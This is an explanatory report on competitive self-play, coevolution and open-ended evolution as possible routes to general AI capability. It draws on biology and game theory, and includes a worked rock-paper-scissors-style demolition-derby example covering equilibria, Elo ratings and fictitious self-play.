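# Competitive Self-Play and Open-Ended Evolution as Routes to General AI Capability

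## What are self-play and open-ended evolution?

Self-play means training a computer program by having it compete against current or earlier versions of itself. The idea goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's draughts-playing program of 1959. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, shogi, StarCraft II and Stratego among the games in which self-play has since reached or passed human level.

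Open-ended evolution is a process that keeps producing new and more complex forms without settling into a stable state. Life on Earth is the usual example. Artificial life is a field that tries to recreate lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry. Its researchers have been trying for more than thirty years to produce open-ended evolution in a machine.

A hypothesis about competition links self-play and open-ended evolution. Living things faced harder and harder problems without a designer to set them, and many of those problems came from other living things that were also evolving. If competition produced harder problems in nature, competition between learning programs might do the same, and might push the programs towards general ability as well as skill at one game.

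### Reward and selection

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. For example, an agent that drives a simulated car reads distance sensors and sets the steering and accelerator. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Today that rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. In the classic description, given by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent has to learn how to behave by interacting with a changing environment. Reward, a number that the environment returns after an action, guides the learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) traces the principle to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose 1911 Law of Effect held that actions with favourable outcomes tend to recur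 and actions that cause discomfort tend not to.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the cycle. At each time step the agent receives an observation, and its policy assigns a probability to every action open to it. The agent takes one of them, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward comes back. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

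r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Somebody has to choose the rewards, and the choice matters a good deal: if an agent gets 1 for winning and 0 for everything else, training strengthens whatever wins, and nothing in the formula asks for more than that.

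An evolutionary algorithm instead keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the better ones. *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, by Eiben and Smith, describes the steps. The designer first chooses how to encode a solution as data (the genotype) and writes a fitness function, which scores each solution. The algorithm then creates a starting population, scores its members, and selects parents with a bias towards high scorers. Mutation copies one parent with a few random changes, while recombination mixes the data of two or more. The algorithm next selects which parents and offspring to keep, and repeats the cycle. Eiben and Smith quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says that variation, heredity, and selection together must produce evolution.

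Heredity is the easiest ingredient to overlook. Offspring must resemble their parents, and similar individuals must have similar fitness. If a small change to a good design gave a result no better than a random guess, selection could not build on good designs. When these conditions hold, evolutionary algorithms can find designs that experts would not. Eiben and Smith give the example of an antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft. The algorithm tried thousands of designs, many in shapes that an antenna engineer would be unlikely to draw, and one of the results flew. They caution that such algorithms approximate, so a good evolved solution may not be the best possible one.

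A genotype can also encode the parameters of a neural network, so reinforcement learning and evolution can both improve a policy.

### Fixed tasks and moving ones

NASA's engineers could change their requirements for the antenna, but the requirements did not change in response to better designs. In most machine learning, the task likewise does not change as the program improves, so once the program has mastered it, there is nothing more to learn.

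In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use Go to show how adding an opponent can make an easy problem hard. In a one-player version, the player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to work out. The board and the aim stay the same when a second player joins and places a white stone after each black one. But the two players now block each other as they compete for territory, and the result is Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

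The score of a policy π on a fixed task depends only on π, but its score in a contest, u(π, π′), also depends on the opponent's policy π′. An agent's score can therefore fall when its opponent improves, even if the agent has not got worse, and the agent must then improve to regain its old score.

In self-play, as Zhang and colleagues define it, an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one side's policy stays frozen while the other side learns to beat it, and then they swap. The mix of opponents varies between systems. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*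 (2019). Leibo and colleagues explain that self-play is attractive because the learner always has a partner of about its own strength. As the learner improves, so do its opponents, which creates a sequence of ever harder tasks that no designer has to set. This sequence is called an automatic curriculum.

The term "self-play" is sometimes used more loosely. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of one family of search-and-learning methods, found many papers that claimed to use self-play even though none of their policies learned by playing another version of itself. It suggests that the lack of an accepted definition may be to blame. The strict sense is the useful one here because the argument about competition depends on an opponent that improves.

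Coevolution is the evolutionary counterpart of self-play. In biology, it means that two or more species influence each other's evolution, whether in friendly or hostile ways. In computing, as *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) explains, a coevolutionary algorithm measures an individual's fitness by how well it does with or against others, instead of using a predefined fitness function. There may be two populations, such as predators and prey, or a single population whose members compete with each other. The single-population version is very close to self-play, and *MatrixWorld* (2023) calls self-play a kind of competitive coevolution. In most cases, the remaining difference is that self-play changes the policy by reinforcement, while coevolution changes it by selection among many individuals.

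A rising score means progress on a fixed task, but it may not in a contest where the opponent is also changing. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) states that fitness in competitive coevolution signifies only relative strength. For example, in a symmetric zero-sum game, where both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy that plays an exact copy of itself must score zero on average, whether it is a novice or a master. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, explain what this means for experiments with simulated predator and prey robots. If neither population's fitness changes, both may have stagnated or both may have improved at the same pace. If the predators' fitness rises, the predators may have become better hunters, or the prey may have become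 worse at escaping.

Researchers distinguish local progress, against current competitors, from historical progress, against earlier ones, and global progress, against all possible ones. Only global progress would show that an agent has become good at the game in general, but nobody can measure it completely, because that would require testing the agent against every possible opponent. Experimenters instead test the agent against opponents it has not met.

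### Evolution that does not stop

Coevolution can run for a very long time without producing anything new. When coevolution or another process does keep producing new things, it is called open-ended evolution. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of about a trillion microbial species alone, and notes that, as far as anyone knows, the mechanisms that produced them are still operating.

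In 1999, the artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor gave an accessible definition of an open-ended system as one whose components continue to evolve new forms "rather than grinding to a halt" at some optimal or stable position. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects this definition and several others. Mark Bedau's definition (1998) requires significantly new kinds of adaptive response to significantly new kinds of challenge, while that of Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues (2008) requires the possibility of an indefinite increase in complexity. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) does not require growing complexity, only that a system keep generating novel structures or behaviours without falling into a fixed state or a cycle. The field has no consensus definition, and the one at the head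 of this section is relatively demanding because it requires both novelty and growing complexity.

It is hard to say which kinds of novelty should count as open-ended. A machine that prints random numbers will keep producing new sequences, but hardly anyone would compare it with the biosphere. Packard and colleagues discuss a less obvious case, a deliberately simple model by Arend Hintze that endlessly generates new entities that are all different but statistically very similar. To exclude such cases, they require new entities to be "interesting", though they admit that the word is vague and subjective. Formal definitions of open-endedness are largely attempts to replace it.

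Evolution and open-endedness can also occur separately. Many evolutionary algorithms find a good answer and stop, while Packard and colleagues count the stream of human patents as open-ended, although it doesn't involve genes.

### Winning, novelty and general capability

Discussions of self-play often conflate three claims about a program: that it wins its game, that it keeps producing new things, and that it is generally capable. Existing systems show why this is a mistake.

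Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that won at Go, as open-ended to a human observer, because during training it kept finding policies that surprised expert players but that they could still learn from. But they class it as narrow. Self-play at Go will not by itself yield science or technology that depends on combining insights from unrelated fields.

Strength and variety can even move in opposite directions. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* reports an experiment in which a language model writes small programs for Core War, a game where programs try to crash each other inside a shared computer memory. The model writes each new program to beat all of its predecessors. Over many rounds, the programs did better against human-written rivals that had played no part in their evolution. Yet separate runs with different starting programs drifted towards similar behaviour.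 This suggests that the pressure to win was narrowing the range of behaviour, which is unexpected in an open-ended process, though it does not prove that novelty ran out within any one run.

Foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, are the opposite case. Hughes and colleagues considered those of 2024 general but not open-ended because they learned from a fixed body of data. They argued that an observer who had fully modelled that data would eventually find nothing new in the models' output. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this argument weakens once developers retrain a model on fresh data, including some from the model's own interactions.

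From here on, general capability means performance on tasks unlike those the system trained on. This is narrower than some familiar definitions. Hughes and colleagues define it as human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, and Leibo and colleagues as adapting to a diverse set of complex environments. But if breadth were enough, a program could qualify by practising a thousand tasks one after another. The hypothesis about competition makes the stronger claim that skill gained against rivals will be useful elsewhere, and only tasks the program has not practised can test that.

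"Unlike" is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed scale for it. A new opponent in the same game is barely a new task, so this report counts the Core War results as robustness, although Sakana AI describes them as increasingly general strategies. A new map or terrain is a somewhat harder test, and a different game is harder still. A task from another field, with no opponent, would be the most informative test.

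AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in simulated three-dimensional worlds, is somewhere in the middle. Its task space held 25 billion variants, and a curriculum selected those the agent was likely to learn most from. As training went on, the agent could handle more of the environments its designers had held out for testing. This is evidence of generality within one family of worlds, but it does not show what the agent could do outside them. Hughes and colleagues say the novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limits of the task space and the agent's network.

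### Two contests between human teams

Machines can compete without self-play. Slashdot's *New AI Challenge Is All About Wanton Destruction* (2010) announced the Demolition Derby, a contest founded by researchers at the University of Würzburg in which simulated cars try to wreck each other. By 2012 it was part of GECCO, a large conference on evolutionary computation, and the call for entries in SIGEVO's *Competitions* (2012) asked people to email finished driving programs.

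The US defence research agency DARPA held the other contest in April 2017 at Camp Roberts in California, where students from the Army, Navy and Air Force academies played capture the flag against each other with swarms of small drones. According to DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Live-Fly Competition Begins* (2017), more than 40 students took part and had been working on their tactics since the previous September.

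Human teams entered both contests, and neither was a self-play training run. The derby's call for entries did not specify a method, so teams could tune their cars beforehand by evolution or self-play, but the contest only ranked the finished entries.

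## Why might competition select for general ability?

The argument that competition leads to general ability runs as follows:

1. Rivals of similar strength set each other tasks that are hard but not hopeless.
2. When one rival improves, the task changes for the others, so new tasks keep coming.
3. If the tasks are varied enough, general skills pay better than special tricks.
4. Enough competition in a rich enough world therefore produces general ability.

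Biologists had developed most of these ideas by the end of the 1970s, and AI researchers later borrowed them. The argument depends most on the third premise, because rivals could supply each other with well-matched, ever-changing tasks and still get better at only one thing.

### Tasks of the right difficulty

A learner gains little from a task that is far too hard or far too easy. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, repeats an example from the researchers Stanley and Lehman that nobody could breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests, because all the bacteria would fail and selection could not distinguish between them. If a game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the learner wins with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). This is zero if the learner always wins or always loses, and largest at p = ½, when the opponent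 is its equal.

Suitable tasks can also come from sources other than rivals. AdA's designers used a curriculum to select them from a huge set of variants, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that engineers could provide a smooth progression of increasingly hard intelligence tests. Using rivals instead saves labour. Leibo and colleagues call the difficulty of building enough interesting environments the "problem problem". They propose that life solved it because any species' innovations determine the environment other species must adapt to.

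Rivals in nature can be unevenly matched. A rabbit that fails to escape a fox dies, while a fox that fails to catch a rabbit only misses its dinner, so selection acts more strongly on rabbits than on foxes. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, call this the life-dinner principle and note that the side under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. Self-play avoids this mismatch when both sides have the same role, because the opponent is a copy of the learner. When one side hunts and the other flees, one can become so much better than the other that neither learns much.

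### Tasks that keep changing

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen published evidence from the fossil record that the probability of extinction within any group stays roughly constant through time. This was unexpected because, if species were adapting to fixed surroundings, a group that had been adapting for longer should be safer. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, describes Van Valen's explanation that species evolve in networks with other evolving species. A species that improves gains no lasting safety, because its competitors, predators and parasites improve too. Van Valen called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

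The hypothesis explains why tasks keep changing, but not why the changes would have a consistent direction. In a passage quoted in *101 evolutionary arms races and life* (2013), Dawkins and Krebs argue that a lineage without evolving rivals would change direction only when conditions such as the climate changed, and that each change would be as likely to reverse the previous one as to continue it. Rivals make the direction consistent because an adaptation on one side leads to a counter-adaptation on the other. Foxes and rabbits, for example, each become faster in response to the other. Dawkins and Krebs call this escalation an arms race.

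Putting competitors together is not enough to start an arms race, though. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, modelled a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. They also stress that species can help one another, which makes the ecosystem more productive and leaves more resources for competitors. A model with three species cannot show how common arms races are in nature.

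Rivals can also go round in circles. Leibo and colleagues point out that if the contest works like rock-paper-scissors, the same few challenges keep coming back and nothing accumulates. In the Core War experiment, Sakana AI found that extending the list of past opponents from one to ten cut the number of rock-paper-scissors triples by 77%. But as the list grows, the newest rival makes up a smaller share of the field, so its arrival changes the task less and the arms race slows down.

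### From many tasks to general skill

Dawkins and Krebs classify arms races by whether the two sides belong to the same species and whether the race is symmetric. Foxes and rabbits are in an asymmetric race between species. Self-play is usually closer to a symmetric race within a species. The social-intelligence hypothesis holds that a race of roughly this kind made primates clever.

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, opens with a story about Henry Ford, who is said to have sent inspectors to scrapyards to find out which Model T parts never failed. They reported that the kingpins had years of life left, and Ford ordered that future ones be made to a lower standard. Humphrey expects natural selection to be at least as economical, so if primates are very intelligent, their intelligence must have helped them enough to outweigh its disadvantages. He distinguishes low-level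 intelligence, the ability to expect something because similar things have happened before, from high-level or "creative" intelligence, the ability to work out what a new combination of events will lead to. He describes creative intelligence as especially characteristic of the higher primates, and it is fairly close to what this report means by general capability.

According to one theory, the higher mental faculties evolved to cope with the complexities of social life. Leibo and colleagues describe a version in which an animal rises in its group by manipulating the others. As the others get cleverer, manipulating them takes more intelligence, and this competition continues until anatomy prevents brains from growing any larger.

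In the summary of his article, reproduced in the blog post *Nicholas Humphrey* (2010), Humphrey also writes that styles of thinking suited to social problems colour the behaviour of primates even towards inanimate things. The third premise depends on this kind of transfer, but Humphrey adds "for better or worse". Transfer can be unhelpful, as when someone applies social thinking to the inanimate world by pleading with a storm.

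Competition should favour a general skill when it uses fewer resources than the special tricks it replaces. If each trick uses c resources and solves one task, while the general skill uses C and solves all n tasks that an animal meets, then C must be less than nc. Intelligence has a high C. Shulman and Bostrom list higher energy consumption and slower maturation among its drawbacks, and add that a very deadly environment makes it less worthwhile, since an animal that will soon die has little time to benefit from learning. Harsher competition can therefore favour less intelligence.

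Many arms races also keep n small. Trees compete for sunlight by growing taller, and Heylighen (1993) notes in *The Red Queen Principle* that they end up with the same light on average while putting far more resources into their trunks. Each tree's growth changes the task for its neighbours, as in the second premise, but the new task is always to grow taller. Dawkins and Krebs use brood parasites such as cuckoos as an example of an arms race, and Shulman and Bostrom cite the race between parasites and immune systems as one way selection can favour traits unrelated to intelligence. An arms race can run for millions of years and produce specialised weapons that take many resources to build.

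The Core War experiments compare evolving programs against a fixed opponent with evolving them against a changing one. Sakana AI first took 294 programs written by people and evolved a new program against each. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program could win or draw. But the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs, which suggests that each was specialized against its own opponent. In the many-round contest, by contrast, champions beat or tied a growing share of 317 unseen human programs, even when each new program faced only its immediate predecessor. One evolved program beat about 80% of the human ones.

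Changing opponents therefore favoured broader strategies over narrow ones, as the third premise predicts, though only within one game.

### What AI researchers claim

Leibo and colleagues hypothesise that systems of interacting learners "sometimes" generate their own curriculum, and that the challenges may become more complex "under certain conditions". Their main contribution is an account of how rivals lead a learner to new behaviour. A reinforcement-learning agent normally has to divide its time between the best action it knows and actions it has not tried. In a contest, an agent that always does what seems best will still end up in new situations, because its rivals learn to counter that action and it loses value. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". They leave open whether the resulting challenges are diverse enough. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*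 (2019) soon tested the idea with a game of hide-and-seek.

Clune's more ambitious proposal is to build an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn to produce general AI instead of leaving researchers to design and assemble the parts. It would have to discover the structure of the neural network, the learning algorithm, and the environments in which the agent trains. He argues that this is the only approach known to work, since Darwinian evolution began with simple replicators and produced the human mind. He thinks it is more likely than hand design to produce general AI first, though he is very uncertain.

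Yet Clune argues that self-play in a fixed world would not be enough. He writes that no amount of self-play in virtual football, Go or Dota will produce agents that can drive, write poetry or do science. The opponents in these games improve, but the rest of the world stays the same, which limits what there is to learn. He proposes having an algorithm generate the environments too.

Creating the "rich enough world" mentioned in the conclusion is therefore a research problem. Someone has to decide how to score the environment generator, and Clune thinks that rewarding it directly for producing intelligence would probably fail. One difficulty is that the steps towards a major invention often look nothing like the invention. The microwave oven, for example, came from work on radar, and rewarding engineers for heating food faster would probably not have led to it.

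Hughes and colleagues argue in their 2024 position paper that open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence. A superhuman system would, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human, so it would have to make discoveries that its training data does not contain. This argument does not imply that competition can produce open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues explain the narrowness of self-play much as Clune does. The rules of a game keep the search for new strategies manageable but also confine it. To widen the search, they would use models trained on human data to propose variations and judge which are interesting.

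More recently, Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, questioned the choice of games. Researchers picked chess and Go largely because people had long played them, and Hongler and Emil know of no such two-player game designed with general intelligence in mind. They propose instead a large family of text games, scored using the probability a language model assigns to one text given another. For example, a hint is useful if it raises the probability the model assigns to a problem's solution. Since no single game covers all abilities, they suggest exploring the space of games by a process inspired by evolution. They mainly aim to measure general ability, and whether training on such games would produce it is a separate question.

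*Digital Red Queen*, from January 2026, suggests more modestly that simple self-play could be useful in other adversarial fields, such as computer security and the fight against drug resistance. This is a much weaker claim than saying that competition leads to general intelligence.

### Why so few lineages became intelligent

Nearly all organisms have competitors, predators or parasites, yet most organisms are microbes, which have little general ability. That is odd if competition selects for general ability.

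Arms races have not made other animals as intelligent as humans, partly because intelligence takes a lot to sustain and many arms races do not require it. Leibo and colleagues concede that their mechanism should work just as strongly on other animals. They attribute the difference to humans' exceptionally long cultural memory. As a human population grows, people compete harder for resources, and some respond with innovations. Others copy the useful ones, and the population grows again. A larger population is less likely to lose a skill through bad luck, such as the death of the only craftsman who had it.

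They describe another feedback loop that depends more on cooperation. Human groups punished violent members, so over generations people became less aggressive and more tolerant of strangers. This may have helped them communicate better and eventually develop language, which in turn made it easier to agree on whom to punish. If either account is right, the argument at the head of this section is incomplete, because a lineage also needs a way to keep and build on its solutions to the challenges that competition supplies. In humans, that seems to have depended on teaching, copying and getting along.

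The rarity of intelligence is also easy to exaggerate. Shulman and Bostrom point to octopuses, crows and elephants, which all use tools. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Complex learning and memory therefore evolved several times, in lineages that had long been separate. However, there is only one known case of human-level intelligence.

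### What one success can show

Human evolution proves, as Clune argues, that a simple process can produce general intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom explain why it is weaker evidence of how likely this is. They compare one hypothesis, in which human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life, with another, in which it develops on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Under both, every civilisation that looks back on its own history will find that evolution succeeded, because planets where it failed have nobody to notice (an observer-selection effect).

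How much the effect matters depends on a disputed question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of your group of observers. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. That makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you look at your room number, and seeing the number brings the odds back to even.

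The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom warn that many people will object to drawing such a confident conclusion from so little evidence. On the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved does not help determine whether intelligence evolves easily, and only other evidence can.

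Octopuses and crows provide some evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because observers must find intelligence among their own ancestors but need not find it in distant relatives. Shulman's slides describe three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily; the step from crow-like to human intelligence is very hard; or the worm-like ancestor these animals share with humans happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

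The timing of evolution provides further evidence. A step is "hard" if it would usually take longer than a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows roughly in proportion to tⁿ. So, among planets that complete all n steps within their habitable period T, the share that have finished by time t is about (t/T)ⁿ. Earth took about 4.5 billion years and had perhaps 1.1 billion left. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish this early is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or a little over 20%, and with a hundred it is almost zero. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably few hard steps, with at most one since humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, though even one could be extraordinarily hard.

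The objection therefore weakens the argument from evolution but does not defeat it. A separate problem remains under either assumption. Even if intelligence evolves easily, competition between living things may not have been the main cause.

### The cost of running evolution again

A process that works in nature can still take far too much computation to copy. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate evolution by counting neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), the total would be 10²⁴. They multiply this by ten to include other animals, which gives 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second of simulated time, while detailed models take millions or billions. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run all these neurons a billion times faster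 than real time.

They estimate 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The lower bound is hard to reproduce, since even the least computationally demanding neuron model they mention gives about 10³⁴, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. A century at that rate would multiply the supercomputer's speed by about 10¹⁵, reaching only the bottom of their range.

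Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on forecasting AI estimates a similar quantity, called the evolution anchor, at about 10⁴¹ operations in total. A year at Shulman and Bostrom's rates would take roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, so Cotra's figure is towards the lower end of their range.

Such figures are disputed and could be too high or too low. They may be much too high because natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence. It keeps generating mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck where an engineer would notice the problem and try something else. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this waste could save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they cannot say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. If Earth was lucky, however, the figures could be far too low, because a faithful repetition would have to simulate many planets before intelligence evolved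 on one.

The neuron count also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a simple, abstract environment might be enough, and might even work better than a realistic one if its designers chose it to reward reasoning. But simplifying the environment creates a problem for the argument from competition. Go takes little computation to simulate because it contains so little besides the two players, and Clune objects that self-play in such worlds offers too little to learn.

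## How does self-play training work, and why can it go in circles?

A self-play program repeatedly picks an opponent from the policies it has trained so far, trains a learner against that opponent, and stores the result. Self-play algorithms differ mainly in how they pick the opponent.

Naive self-play trains each new policy against the latest one, so policy 2 trains against policy 1, policy 3 against policy 2, and so on. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that this method assumes a policy that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. A game with this property is transitive. In a non-transitive game, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, so each new policy can beat its predecessor without improving overall.

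### An invented derby

Suppose two cars meet in a demolition derby, and each driver must use one of three styles. A Charger drives straight at the other car, a Lurker waits by the wall for a chance to strike, and a Dodger keeps moving and hits cars that have missed it. The styles and the win rates below are invented for illustration.

| Style | Against Charger | Against Lurker | Against Dodger | Average against the other two |
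|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | – | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Lurker | 30% | – | 70% | 50% |
| Dodger | 80% | 30% | – | 55% |

Score a win as 1 and a loss as −1. A driver who wins with probability p then has an expected payoff of 2p − 1, so Charger gets 0.4 against Lurker, Lurker gets 0.4 against Dodger, and Dodger gets 0.6 against Charger. The best response to an opponent's policy π′ is the policy with the highest payoff against it:

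BR(π′) = arg max over π of u(π, π′)

The best response to Charger is Dodger, the best response to Dodger is Lurker, and the best response to Lurker is Charger. Naive self-play that starts with Charger therefore cycles through Dodger, Lurker and Charger forever. Each new policy beats the previous one in at least 70% of matches, so a developer who looked only at those win rates would think training was going well.

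Choosing the style with the best average record doesn't solve the problem. Dodger has the best average, at 55%, but an opponent who knows it is coming can choose Lurker and win 70% of the time.

A driver can do better by picking a style at random before each match. To find the right proportions, let c, l and d be the shares of Charger, Lurker and Dodger, and require that no style gain or lose against the mixture:

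- Charger: 0.4l − 0.6d = 0
- Lurker: 0.4d − 0.4c = 0
- Dodger: 0.6c − 0.4l = 0

The solution is c = 2/7, l = 3/7 and d = 2/7, or about 29% Charger, 43% Lurker and 29% Dodger. Lurker gets the largest share despite its middling record because Dodger beats Charger so heavily that the mixture needs many Lurkers to keep Dodger from winning more than it loses.

If both drivers use this mixture, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by changing alone. For any number of players, the condition is

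uᵢ(πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ

where π₋ᵢ\* stands for the equilibrium policies of everyone except player i. Exploitability measures how far a policy is from this safe position. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, it is the payoff of the opponent best suited to beating the policy:

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π)

Charger has an exploitability of 0.6, Lurker and Dodger have 0.4 each, and the equilibrium mixture has 0.

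### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium policy will at least break even on average against any opponent, without knowing anything about that opponent. If the game has several equilibria, any of them gives this guarantee. But an equilibrium policy can win less often than a policy suited to a particular opponent. Against a driver who always charges, for example, the equilibrium mixture only breaks even, while a Dodger would win 80% of the time.

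The guarantee disappears with a third player, even if the game is still zero-sum. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who is the odd one out pays one point to each of the others. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would lose two points, and so is everyone showing tails. But if one player follows the heads equilibrium while the other two follow the tails equilibrium, the first player loses two points every round. Even a player who tosses a coin will lose an average of one point per round to two players who always match each other.

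With more than two players, a program's best strategy also depends on which equilibrium the others play. Zhang and colleagues add that finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general games with many players. Some researchers use substitutes that are easier to compute, such as correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. However, these substitutes do not restore the guarantee of breaking even against everyone.

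### Why a single rating hides the cycle

Chess players compare their strength by Elo rating. The Elo model gives each player v a number f(v) and predicts that

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

where α is a positive constant that sets the scale. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between two numbers, it cannot represent a cycle: if Charger has a higher rating than Lurker, and Lurker a higher rating than Dodger, then Charger must have a higher rating than Dodger.

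If the three derby styles play each other equally often, the best-fitting ratings rank Dodger first, Lurker second and Charger third. They predict that Dodger beats Lurker 53% of the time, Lurker beats Charger 53%, and Dodger beats Charger 57%. The true figures are 30%, 30% and 80%, so the predicted favourite is wrong in two of the three pairings.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part, which ratings can describe, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel out. In the derby, each style's rating in the transitive part is its average payoff against all three styles, counting a match against itself as zero. This gives −0.067 for Charger, 0 for Lurker and 0.067 for Dodger, so differences in rating account for at most 0.133 of any result. Subtracting these differences from the payoffs leaves 0.467 in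 every pairing, which is an even game of rock-paper-scissors.

Most real games have both parts. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) concludes from this that matches against one type of opponent cannot establish how strong a strategy is. Balduzzi and colleagues propose comparing whole populations instead. In their measure, relative population performance, each side chooses the best mixture of its own agents, and the score is the expected result when the two mixtures meet.

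### Training against the past

An obvious way to break the cycle is to train against old policies too. In δ-uniform self-play, the program samples opponents evenly from a recent part of its history. If δ is 0, it uses the whole history, and if δ is 1, it uses only the latest policy, which is naive self-play. OpenAI Five made a similar compromise by training against a mix of current and older opponents.

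In fictitious self-play, policy i trains against all i − 1 earlier policies, each chosen as the opponent with probability 1/(i − 1). Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown described in 1951.

In the invented derby, fictitious self-play that starts with Charger produces Dodger three times in a row, because Dodger's large advantage over the stored Charger outweighs its even matches against copies of itself. Lurker becomes the best response only once the store holds three Dodgers, and self-play then produces Lurker seven times. After 25 policies, the store holds 7 Chargers, 7 Lurkers and 11 Dodgers. A driver who draws one of them at random before each match has an exploitability of 0.064, while a driver who always uses the same style has an exploitability of at least 0.4.

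In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium if each round of training finds a true best response, but reinforcement learning only approximates a best response. The newest policy also keeps changing, so a developer who released it alone would be releasing a pure Charger, Lurker or Dodger.

Fictitious self-play is slow because the learner plays many games against old policies that it already beats almost every time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced prioritised fictitious self-play to avoid this waste. A learner A meets a stored opponent B with probability

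f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats X])

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents X, and f is a weighting function. They used two weightings:

- f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, with p above 0, favours opponents that the learner usually loses to and leaves out any that it always beats.
- f(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents of about the learner's own strength.

Suppose a Dodger has one stored copy of each style to train against. With the weighting for hard opponents and p = 1, it meets Lurker in 50% of its games, the Dodger copy in 36% and Charger in 14%. Raising p to 2 increases Lurker's share to 63%. With the weighting for even opponents, the shares are 34% for Lurker, 40% for the Dodger copy and 26% for Charger.

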